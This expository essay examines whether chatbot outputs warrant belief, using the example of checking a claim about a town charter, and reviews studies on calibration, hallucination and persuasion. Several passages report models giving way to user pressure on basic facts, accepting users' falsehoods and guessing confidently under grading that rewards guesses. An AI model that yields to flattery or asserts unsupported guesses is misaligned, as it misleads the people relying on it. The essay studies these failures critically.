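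Language models also propose research ideas. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) describes a test in which 110 research group leaders from the Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found 4,400 suggestions from SciMuse, a system based on a language model. They gave nearly a quarter of the suggestions 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings measure interest, which is a reason to pursue an idea but little evidence of whether it is true. In another trial, a team at Imperial College London asked Google's "AI co-scientist" how certain genes move between bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched a mechanism that the team had confirmed by experiment but not yet published. This is impressive, but it is a single case, and the team could recognise a correct guess because they already had the answer.

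Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano (2025), in *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning*, go further and argue that students learn by evaluating outputs whether or not the outputs are accurate. "Proleptic" reasoning means anticipating objections to an argument. A student might give a chatbot her essay, ask for counterarguments and then work out which ones succeed. She revises the essay to answer the good objections, and she also learns by explaining what is wrong with the bad ones. Kudina and her colleagues connect this with Plato's remark in the *Meno* about tying down true opinions. A student who has answered the main objections to her view has a reason for holding it and is less likely to be talked out of it.

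Kudina and colleagues compare a chatbot to a drunk tutor, who always sounds authoritative and is usually right. Kudina had her students prepare for debates by asking models for, say, two arguments and three counterarguments about using AI in decisions on social benefits. When the students checked the results, they found many made-up academic references. In Ballsun-Stanton's classes, the most effective students never took a factual claim at face value but used it as a starting point for a search. These examples come from the teachers' own classes and have no comparison group, and Kudina and colleagues call such evidence non-conclusive. They also report a less encouraging case from a colleague's critical thinking class, where many low-effort essays had the same structure and flaws because students had entered much the same prompt.

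The claim that accuracy doesn't matter works better for arguments than for facts. A student can often judge a counterargument by thinking about it, and Kudina and colleagues believe the method works best for students who already know the subject. But the organiser can't find out what the charter said just by thinking about it. An inaccurate answer can still help him, but only if it leads him to check the archive.

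### The charter claim in the older categories

Carneades, al-Farabi, Kant, Newman and Cohen developed their categories for human thought and speech. Applying them to the chatbot's sentence goes beyond what they wrote, but it helps show what the organiser may do before he reaches the archive.

Carneades would let the organiser follow the sentence as a persuasive impression, since it appears true, without assenting to it. To see whether it reaches the second grade, the organiser would look for anything that conflicts with it, such as the old resident's memory of buying eggs on Sundays. The clause number, the fine and the churches agree with the sentence but add little support, because the model produces each detail to fit the text before it. For the third grade, he would examine how the answer arose, asking whether the chatbot had run a search, whether his question had assumed a ban, and how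 much anyone had written about the town. The sentence does not reach this grade because the town is obscure and the chatbot ran no search, which are poor conditions for judging, like the unlit room. Carneades would still let him rely on it in a small matter, and he could test it further by reading the charter, as one might prod the rope with a stick.

In al-Farabi's scheme, the organiser's assent is rhetorical if it rests on the answer's fluency or on a general trust in chatbots. He may still act on it, as al-Farabi's farmers and doctors may. But an equally good speech for the other side can remove such assent, and the organiser can easily get one by asking the chatbot to argue that the town allowed Sunday markets. If the new answer convinces him just as quickly, he has learned that the first one convinced him by its eloquence.

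Whether he has an opinion in Kant's sense or is merely persuaded depends on what he takes his grounds to be. He has an opinion if he thinks there may have been a ban, because many towns had one, and knows that this doesn't establish whether his own town did. He may then use the claim provisionally in his inquiries. He is persuaded if he thinks the clause number shows that someone consulted the charter. This could happen even if he said "probably", because on Gava's reading a person can also overestimate the grounds for a mere opinion.

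Most readers probably give most outputs what Newman called credence. They read the sentence, notice nothing wrong and carry on. Newman thought this acceptable for background knowledge, and by that standard the organiser could mention the ban in conversation. But training makes outputs plausible whether they are true or false, so credence is worse at filtering out a chatbot's falsehoods than those of a careless acquaintance, whose false stories often sound odd. The organiser would do well to add "at least, the chatbot says so", like Newman's newspaper reader.

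Cohen's acceptance is the most practical of these attitudes, because the organiser can adopt it deliberately and limit it to a task. He can draft his display on the premise that there was a ban, leave a space for a photograph of the clause, and throw the panel away if the archivist finds no such clause. Merely conjecturing that there was a ban would not entitle him to do even this. But he can accept the premise without knowing how likely it is, so he still has to judge its likelihood before deciding how much work to base on it.

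### A pub quiz and a legal filing

Suppose the organiser is at a pub quiz, and the question is "In what year did this town ban Sunday markets?" A correct answer earns a point, there is no penalty for a wrong one, and the rules forbid looking anything up. If 1931 seems to him the most likely year, he should write it down, even if he gives it only a 20 per cent chance. Nobody will take his answer as a guarantee, since everyone knows that quiz teams guess.

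Now suppose a stallholder sues the council for refusing her a Sunday pitch. The council's lawyer wants to argue that the town has restricted Sunday markets since 1931, and she is thinking of citing the clause from the chatbot's answer. If a false citation would cost the council £20,000 and a reliable check costs £50, she should check whenever

(1 − p) × 20,000 > 50

where p is the probability that the citation is correct. At p = 0.5, the expected loss from not checking is £10,000. At p = 0.99 it is still £200, four times the price of the check. She could save money by skipping the check only if p were above 0.9975, which is far more than she can claim for an unsourced answer about a small town.

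Even then she should not cite the clause unchecked, because in a filing she is asserting that it exists, and the court is entitled to assume that she has grounds for saying so. Good odds do not seem enough for a flat assertion, as with the owner of the lottery ticket. She may plan her case on the premise that the clause exists, much as Cohen's defence lawyer may plan on her client's innocence, but she has to check the charter before she cites it. The quiz and the filing therefore differ both in how much harm a mistake would do and in whether anyone is vouching for the claim.

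The evidence for the ban is the same in both cases. When the stakes are higher, a reader may do less with the chatbot's answer before checking it, as Carneades recognised, even though the answer is no less likely to be true.

Even when the stakes are high, though, a reader should sometimes act before checking. Kudina and colleagues mention a model that generated ways of producing chlorine gas when someone asked for cocktail recipes. A reader who is told that mixing two liquids is safe should not drink the mixture on that basis, but one who is told that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas should put the bottles down at once and check later, like Carneades' fugitive at the ditch. The choice depends on how bad it would be to act on the output if it were false, compared with ignoring it if it were true.

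### Drifting into belief

One objection is that people cannot keep treating an unchecked output as a conjecture. The organiser accepts the ban to draft his display, rereads his draft several times, and by the end of the week believes it. Cohen's distinction strengthens the objection, because acceptance is voluntary but belief usually isn't, so deciding not to believe the sentence may have no effect. Newman noticed that people can forget their reasons and go on assenting, and they could just as easily forget that they never had any reasons.

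The natural reply is to write the warning down. Kudina and colleagues quote Charles Darwin's rule of immediately writing down any fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. The organiser could write "chatbot, not checked" beside the sentence and leave the note there until he has seen the clause. Kudina and colleagues recommend having students annotate their chat logs, and warn that a student who treats suggestions as true will let made-up material into her work. A teacher can require the annotations, but nobody supervises the organiser. His note also protects only people who see it, and it will probably disappear when someone copies the sentence into the newsletter.

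The objection gives readers a reason to take precautions, but it does not show that belief was the right attitude. It also counts against using unverified outputs as premises for long periods. If the organiser can see the charter on Tuesday, he has little reason to spend the weekend designing a display around what it might contain.

### Choosing which conjectures to test

Peirce complained that "proposals for hypotheses inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while verifying each one takes time, energy and money. Chatbots make this imbalance much worse. A chatbot could produce 40 claims about the town's history in a minute, and the organiser would need more than 13 hours to check them separately at 20 minutes each.

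Curtis-Trudel and colleagues, who quote Peirce's complaint, warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which a system makes ideas seem more worth investigating than they are. The ideas may look more plausible or fruitful than they are, or researchers may pursue poor ones merely because the system makes it easy. They cite a study in which evaluators found model-generated ideas about language processing less fruitful than experts' ideas, even when expert researchers carried them out. This is a reason for caution about the SciMuse ratings, which came from researchers who had only read the suggestions.

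Automation may also make testing less laborious. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes a system named POPPER, which takes a hypothesis from a person or a model and repeatedly tries to refute it with data. It measures evidence with e-values, which it can multiply together as tests accumulate. If the hypothesized effect does not exist, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the system can keep testing without steadily raising its risk of a false alarm. This could help with hypotheses about genes or prices, for which large datasets exist, but not with a hypothesis about a charter that nobody has scanned.

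The organiser would benefit more from testing fewer claims and testing them together. Duerr and Fischer recommend comparing what a person would gain from each idea with what it would require. The ban matters to his display, but he can leave out the fine because its amount does not. He can settle the year, the clause and the ban in one visit to the archive. Better still, he could ask the archivist what the charter said about markets, because her answer would be useful even if the chatbot's sentence was wrong in every detail.

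These comparisons also help to answer the complaint that if outputs about the 39th president and the charter are conjectures, and so is a cake recipe, calling them conjectures does not tell a reader which to check. Defenders can reply that some conjectures are more worth testing than others, and that some outputs fail even as conjectures. "The town has long had a complicated relationship with its markets" rules out almost nothing, so there is no point in testing it. Popper noticed that soothsayers protect their predictions with the same kind of vagueness.

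But in this reply, the reader's choices depend on the stakes, the effort involved and the output's likely accuracy, and calling the output a conjecture adds little. Treating the answer about Jimmy Carter as a conjecture also seems excessive if chatbots almost never get such questions wrong and the reader has good reason to think so. The view works best as a default for outputs whose error rate the reader cannot estimate, such as the one about the charter. The reader may use these outputs to decide where to look and, when a mistake would do little harm, what to do, but should not vouch for them.

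## Whether models hold what they say and show how sure they are

A chatbot could help a reader decide what to check by wording its guesses differently from its well-supported answers, even if nobody has measured its error rate on charters. Something in the model would have to vary with how good the support was, and the wording would have to reveal it. People manage this to some extent. The archivist speaks firmly about a clause she has read and hedges about one she half remembers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubt that a model can do the same, since they regard even "I'm not sure" as text the model produces because it is probable. Cappelen and Dever, who credit chatbots with beliefs, have more reason to expect that it can.

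Researchers have mostly tested this by looking at how models behave. They argue with them to see whether their answers change, ask them what a speaker could sensibly say, give them good and bad evidence, and compare their confidence with their accuracy.

### Arguing with a model

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models keep to basic facts in an argument. They use "core belief" for a belief, such as that the Earth is round, that a person could give up only by revising many others. People tend to keep these beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them, as when someone can't find the flaw in Zeno's proof that nothing moves but still believes that things move.

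The researchers chose five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Each conversation began with one of these, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressed the model without offering evidence for the falsehood. They appealed to friendship, argued that a model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its style of arguing. They counted it as a failure if the model endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement, but not if it admitted some uncertainty while still affirming the fact.

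All eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, gave way, typically after three to eight turns. In February 2026 the researchers tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some resisted the appeals to friendship but gave way after longer arguments about whether a model can know anything.

This test is very strict. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a single failure as enough, and they do not report how often the models failed. They also treat suspending judgement as a failure, although Descartes suspended judgement about arithmetic for a similar reason, and philosophy students do so in seminars without losing their ability to do everyday arithmetic. They tested no people for comparison. Their observation that no model, at the point of giving way, kept the fact while conceding that it could not answer the argument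 follows from their definition, because a model that did this would not have counted as giving way. The results show that a determined user could talk these models out of basic facts, but they do not establish that the models have no core beliefs.

Ordinary users are more likely to make a mistaken remark than to argue at length for a flat Earth. In an article in Stuff (2026), researchers describe a test of how models respond to such remarks. A model first generated true and false statements about a film or book, then judged them in a separate conversation. The researchers next mentioned one of the false statements as though it were true, for instance by saying how much they loved a scene that does not exist. Models sometimes accepted a statement they had already identified as false.

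University of Arizona News' *Study* describes tests of seven models in long conversations. When users repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same falsehood. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably. Four of the models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. The newest model dates from early 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current chatbots. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics, which is the most useful finding for the organiser. If he tells a chatbot that the charter dates from 1928, its agreement is very little evidence that the date is right.

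Models can also stick to the facts when the question is about something else. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, had a user state a belief, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and then ask whether he believed it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. Fifteen models, all now old, answered 92.1 per cent of these questions correctly when the belief was true but only 54.4 per cent when it was false. They did better, at 80.7 per cent, when the question was about someone else's belief. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* describes a later version with 24 models and reports that they failed to correct users' false beliefs. That is almost the reverse of the problem in the 2024 test, where the models only had to acknowledge what the user believed.

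Training could explain both kinds of mistake. Raters may reward agreeable answers, which would make a model give way, and may also reward corrections of misinformation, which would make it correct a user who only wanted his belief acknowledged. Training could also explain why newer models hold out longer. Sokol and colleagues note that OpenAI reports training GPT-5 to flatter users less, and that Anthropic describes training data on user pushback for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

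A stable answer is therefore compatible with both belief and trained habit. Sokol and colleagues rightly add that an origin in training does not rule out belief, since most people learned that the Earth is round from teachers who would have marked any other answer wrong. They suggest testing whether a model's resistance extends to unfamiliar arguments and to facts that its developers have not specifically trained it to defend. Such resistance would be better evidence of a settled commitment, but it would not show that the claim was true. A chatbot could defend the wrong clause number against every challenge because it had learned the number from an inaccurate web page.

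### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, although nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half contradicts what asserting the first half implies. The problem doesn't arise when someone only reads the sentence aloud, because they aren't asserting it.

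Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models recognise this. They used eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5. For each of 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", they asked the models whether a speaker named Robin made sense if she sincerely added "but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. When the researchers explained that Robin was reading the statement from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning switched on and by 40 with it off. The same change raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points respectively. The models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting the statement or reading it out, and not just to familiar wording.

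The researchers also asked which norm of assertion the models apply. Suppose Robin has seen inspection results showing that a glass skywalk is safe, but she looks down and believes it isn't. If people should assert only what they have justification for, she may say it is safe and even add that she doesn't believe it. If they should assert only what they believe, she may say it is unsafe, despite her evidence. The models rated how likely Robin was to say various things in twelve situations. The ratings from three of the four model families fitted the belief norm best, while those from the fourth, K2-Horizon, fitted both norms equally well when it reasoned step by step.

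The apparent conflict with the experiments on people by Kneer and by Marsili and Wiegmann, which favoured justification, may arise from the questions asked. Those experiments asked what a speaker may or must say, whereas Zheng and colleagues asked what Robin was likely to say. A frightened person will probably call the skywalk unsafe, whether or not she should. The ratings may therefore reflect the models' predictions about speech more than the norm they apply to it.

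Zheng and colleagues then reversed the question and asked what situation Robin might be in if she said the paradoxical sentence. A model that reasoned about speakers would pick only the situations in which it had rated the sentence as possible, but most models also picked others. With reasoning switched on, the four model families accepted on average between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations that their own ratings had ruled out. Claude and the Qwen models mentioned Moore in their reasoning text more than 89 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and were not deriving it from what assertion requires of a speaker.

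None of this shows whether a model believes its own outputs, because the questions were all about Robin. A person can know the rules for promising and never intend to keep a promise. But the paradox does show something odd about chatbots' disclaimers. Suppose the chatbot repeats that the charter banned Sunday markets and adds that, as an AI, it has no beliefs. If it is asserting the ban, then like Moore's speaker it is asserting something while denying that it believes it. If it asserts nothing, as Butlin and Viebahn hold, adding the disclaimer is no stranger than Robin reading from her worksheet.

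### Response to evidence

If a model has beliefs, they should respond to evidence. Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree, measured by probability. Evidence E supports a hypothesis H if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is higher than P(H), the probability of H without it. E counts against H if P(H | E) is lower, and is irrelevant if the two probabilities are equal.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested two models against these rules, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both now old. They asked questions with and without an accompanying text and had the model state its confidence in its answer. GPT-4o gave these results on 200 science questions:

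| Accompanying text | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Accurate supporting text | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Text that conflicts with the accurate one | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Accurate text with conflicting sentences added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Text about a different question | 86.1% | 70% |
| Right answer, reached by guessing or vague memory | 90.2% | 88% |

GPT-4o's confidence rose with supporting text and fell with conflicting text, as it should. But irrelevant text lowered its confidence more than conflicting text did, although under the Bayesian rule it should have had no effect. In other tests, both models stated more confidence when the text cited an authoritative source than when it cited an anonymous post, though better evidence did not always make their answers more accurate.

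Some of the apparent failures are less clear. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo misleading solutions to school mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from 74 to 93.1 per cent while its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 per cent. The confidence figures are for whatever answer the model gave, so the rise doesn't necessarily show that it grew surer in the face of contrary evidence. A pupil who trusted a bad worked solution would also become surer of the wrong answer. The models' accuracy also improved when the text they were given reached the right answer by vague memory. Kim and colleagues consider this a failure to recognise unreliable evidence, but a vague memory is usually better than no evidence.

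These tests count against the most dismissive view of outputs, because the models' outputs did depend on evidence. They do not establish belief, any more than a thermometer's readings do. Like Liang and colleagues' study of an imaginary shop, they concern only evidence that someone gave the model.

### Calibration

A source is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its statements that are true. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and another 100 with 60 per cent. It is calibrated if 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are true. If 70 of the first group and 60 of the second are true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points in the first group and calibrated in the second. Researchers call the average gap over all 200 answers the expected calibration error, which here is 10 percentage points, or 0.10.

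Calibration differs from accuracy. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of days, but her forecasts can't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. A useful source must also assign higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to those that turn out false.

Kim and colleagues found that calibration depended heavily on what information the model was given. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 92.4 per cent when it had no worked solution, but it got only 24 per cent right, and its calibration error was 0.684. When it was given a correct solution, its stated confidence averaged 99.1 per cent, it got 97 per cent right, and the error fell to 0.033. Stated confidence was nearly the same in both cases, so a user who saw only that number could hardly have told the two cases apart.

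A model's confidence can also show in the probabilities it gives to tokens, and these may be better calibrated than its words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the first phase of training tends to calibrate these probabilities. Training reduces the error −log P on the text that comes next. If the model systematically gave too much probability to some class of statements, lowering those probabilities would reduce the error, so training tends to remove the excess. The paper cites OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities closely matched the model's accuracy after the first phase but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards some answers over others.

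Chat users normally see neither the model's probabilities nor a stated percentage, so good calibration in either may not help them, as DeVilling's trivia example showed.

### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model will produce some falsehoods after the first phase of training, even if its training text contains none. Imagine a pile of statements in which half are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Someone sorts the pile by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If *m* is the share of the pile that this method sorts wrongly, then

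share of false outputs ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid answers, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration. For someone's birthday, the valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.005. If a calibrated model's probabilities missort 30 per cent of a pile of birthday claims, at least 59 per cent of its outputs about birthdays must be false.

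A model will be bad at telling true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. It can learn spelling from regularities, but it can't work out a person's birthday from her name. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts like birthdays, the rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The share that appear once indicates how many facts the text leaves out, much as a birdwatcher who saw many species only once on a walk has probably missed others. The number of a clause in a small town's charter is more like a birthday than a national capital, which appears repeatedly.

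A model can make mistakes even when it has the information it needs. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", though the word was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. More reasoning can correct this kind of mistake, but it can't supply a clause number that the model has never encountered.

The proof concerns models that have completed only the first phase of training, and later training can teach a model to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore denies that such errors are inevitable, though it accepts that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions are unanswerable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would want to use such a program, but it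 shows that a machine can answer questions without producing falsehoods.

### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models continue to guess after post-training partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

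p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

which is better than the zero it would get for abstaining, however small *p* is. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. With one point per correct answer, the second scores 70 and the first 60, although the second gave 30 false answers and the first gave none. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, the first still scores 60 but the second drops to 40.

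More generally, if a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). A tester who wants answers only above a confidence threshold *t* should therefore set L = t / (1 − t). That gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent (the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake) and 9 for 90 per cent. A chatbot with a 50 per cent chance of being right about the charter gains half a point on average by answering under ordinary grading. With a penalty of 3, it loses a point on average, so it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, as some school examinations do, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't.

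Real models show the same effect. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

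The calculation correctly shows that ordinary grading favours guessing, but it doesn't prove that grading is the main reason models guess. Raters who prefer confident answers would have a similar effect. The comparison also shows that a developer can release a model that abstains more often, even though this lowers its accuracy score. Still, developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so the incentive probably has some effect.

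### Abstention in recent models

Kalai and colleagues also ran SimpleQA on four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model how much credit it would get for abstaining, which is equivalent to stating a penalty for errors. The models abstained more often when abstaining earned more credit. But all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

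With a penalty of 3, a model scores below zero only if it gives more than one wrong answer for every three right ones. Each model scored below zero, so fewer than 75 per cent of the answers it chose to give were correct, although the scoring made it worth answering only above 75 per cent confidence. At the higher penalty, fewer than 90 per cent were correct. SimpleQA asks about obscure matters, such as the years in which a Mexican general was vice president, so the models would presumably do better on everyday questions, but the organiser's question is closer to the obscure ones.

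The researchers then had each model answer every question twice, independently, and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models, so disagreement between answers is some evidence that they are guesses. Similarly, in 2025 DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts, despite an instruction to answer only if it knew. The method also lowered accuracy under ordinary grading, because the models sometimes discarded a right answer. When the scoring was stated, it improved every model's score at every penalty tested, though the researchers used a slightly different version where there was no penalty.

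This is fairly good evidence that something in a model distinguishes its guesses from its better-supported answers. However, the wording of its answers often doesn't reflect this difference. The organiser cannot tell from a single answer about the charter whether the model would have produced a different clause on a second attempt.

### Warrant without belief

If a chatbot's stated confidence were well calibrated on questions like his, the organiser could use it without deciding whether the chatbot believes anything. If it rains on seven in ten of the days when a weather program gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, its forecast gives people a reason to take an umbrella, though few would say that the program believes it will rain. On the instrument account, the program's record gives them that reason. Likewise, a 50 per cent label on the sentence about the ban would justify the organiser in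 being about half sure of it and in checking the archive before he printed the leaflet.

Belief without calibration would be less useful to him, as with the confident stranger at the bus stop.

The calibration would have to hold for the kind of question being asked. A chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time overall could put "95 per cent" beside every answer and be perfectly calibrated overall. But if it does much worse on obscure local history, that label beside the clause number would make the organiser far too confident.

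## Whether persuasiveness is a sign of truth

The chatbot's answer about the charter didn't include a probability that it was correct, so the organiser might judge it by how convincing it is. Bayes' theorem shows how much persuasiveness should count. The theorem is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 per cent gives odds of 1, and 80 per cent gives odds of 4.

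posterior odds = prior odds × P(convincing | true) / P(convincing | false)

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the organiser reads the answer, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a convincing answer if the claim is true divided by the probability of one if it is false.

Suppose the organiser first thinks a ban is 50 per cent likely, and finds 80 per cent of true answers about charters convincing but only 20 per cent of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a convincing answer should raise his probability to 80 per cent. A more persuasive chatbot might convince him with 90 per cent of its true answers and 85 per cent of its false ones. The ratio is then about 1.06, and a convincing answer should raise his probability only to about 51 per cent. He learns almost nothing from being convinced,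 because this chatbot would probably have convinced him even if its answer were false.

He would learn more if the second chatbot failed to convince him. That happens with 10 per cent of its true answers and 15 per cent of its false ones, so his probability should fall to 40 per cent. False answers can also convince him more often than true ones, because a source that makes up clause numbers can always supply detail, while one that keeps to the records sometimes has little to say. If 80 per cent of false answers convinced him but only 60 per cent of true ones did, a convincing answer should lower his probability to about 43 per cent.

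The ratio depends on the reader as well as the chatbot. The archivist has read many charters, so few false answers about them would convince her, and her being convinced is fairly good evidence. (Iizuka's discerning reader is a special case, in which the reader judges true and false answers equally well.)

### Epistemic learned helplessness

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a subject on which his own ratio was close to 1. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't understand how he had believed Velikovsky, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which won him back. After several more rounds, he tried other unorthodox historians. Their theories also seemed practically proven, but they contradicted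 one another, since Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology say about it. He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, their convincingness is no evidence either way and he should keep the view he started with. This is what Bayes' theorem requires when the likelihood ratio is 1.

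A reader can use Alexander's comparison without knowing which theory is true, because if five incompatible theories all convince him, at least four of them are false. The organiser runs a small version of this test if he asks the chatbot to argue the other side, as he might to test his assent in al-Farabi's scheme. But the test doesn't show what share of false theories would convince him. Alexander was reading some of the most gifted cranks in the field, and there may be hundreds of less gifted ones who convince nobody.

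The calculation does not support Alexander's statement that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right. A theory with a 2 per cent chance of being true before he heard the argument still has a 2 per cent chance afterwards. He also needs a reason to prefer the professors other than finding their arguments convincing. One reason could be that archaeologists can build their reputations by exposing one another's mistakes.

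He reserves this attitude for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most cases. He also accepts that the attitude has a drawback. People who keep taking arguments seriously are more likely to end up believing Velikovsky, but he thinks only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

### How far the defeat spreads

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that many more beliefs may soon be in the position of Alexander's beliefs about ancient history. Its premises are that AI systems will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that technical problems in training make it plausible that they will not be reliably truthful. If highly persuasive arguments from such systems become common, the paper argues, people will have an undercutting defeater for beliefs they formed through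 argument and will lose warrant for them. It also warns that these systems could worsen motivated reasoning. Someone who wants to believe a claim could presumably ask them for an excellent argument for it.

The second premise matters more than the first. If a system were extremely persuasive but argued only for truths, its likelihood ratio would be enormous and people would be right to believe it. The danger comes from a system that is equally persuasive when it argues for falsehoods.

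The defeater also affects arguments by people if readers can't tell who wrote them. Suppose human arguments convince a reader 80 per cent of the time when their conclusions are true and 20 per cent when they are false, while the figures for models are 90 and 85 per cent. If half of the arguments she meets come from models, the combined figures are 85 and 52.5 per cent, a ratio of about 1.6. If she initially thought a claim equally likely to be true or false, a convincing argument for it should then leave her about 62 per cent sure. If she could tell that a person wrote the argument, she could be 80 per cent sure. Honest labels therefore protect human authors as well as readers, which is another reason for rules like those on LessWrong.

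Some beliefs formed through argument should keep their warrant. The slave boy in the *Meno* could count the triangles in the square, and a false proof that short would be unlikely to fool anyone who counted. Longer arguments are less safe, which is why Newman's mathematician waited for his colleagues to confirm his proof. Beliefs that people formed through argument before language models existed also keep whatever warrant they had, though Alexander's experience suggests that on some subjects they never had much.

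The defeater also removes only the support that comes from an answer's persuasiveness. If a chatbot is right about American presidents 99 per cent of the time, a reader who knows this can be 99 per cent sure of its answer about Jimmy Carter before considering how convincing it sounds. She can remain that sure even if its false answers would have sounded just as convincing. The defeater removes more of the organiser's support because he has no good record of accuracy to rely on for answers about charters, and most of his support comes from how the answer sounds.

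A person can learn of a reason to doubt a belief, and so lose her justification for it, but go on believing it. In a study by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and ChatGPT corrected it. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their political party. The message reduced the correction's effect by 28 per cent. Here the readers who ignored the warning ended up closer to the truth, but the result also suggests that a warning about persuasive falsehoods might leave much of their effect in place.

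*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* is right that persuasive but untruthful systems can produce undercutting defeat. Whether this defeat is pervasive depends on how much more persuasive models are than people and whether models are more persuasive when they are right.

### Persuasion by volume of claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes models persuasive. In all, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

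Each model followed one of eight instructions. Some came from psychological research, such as instructions to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving models information about the participant added less than half a point.

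The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 of these claims, and professional fact-checkers rated a sample for comparison. Their ratings correlated strongly with the model's (0.84). Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were more accurate than not.

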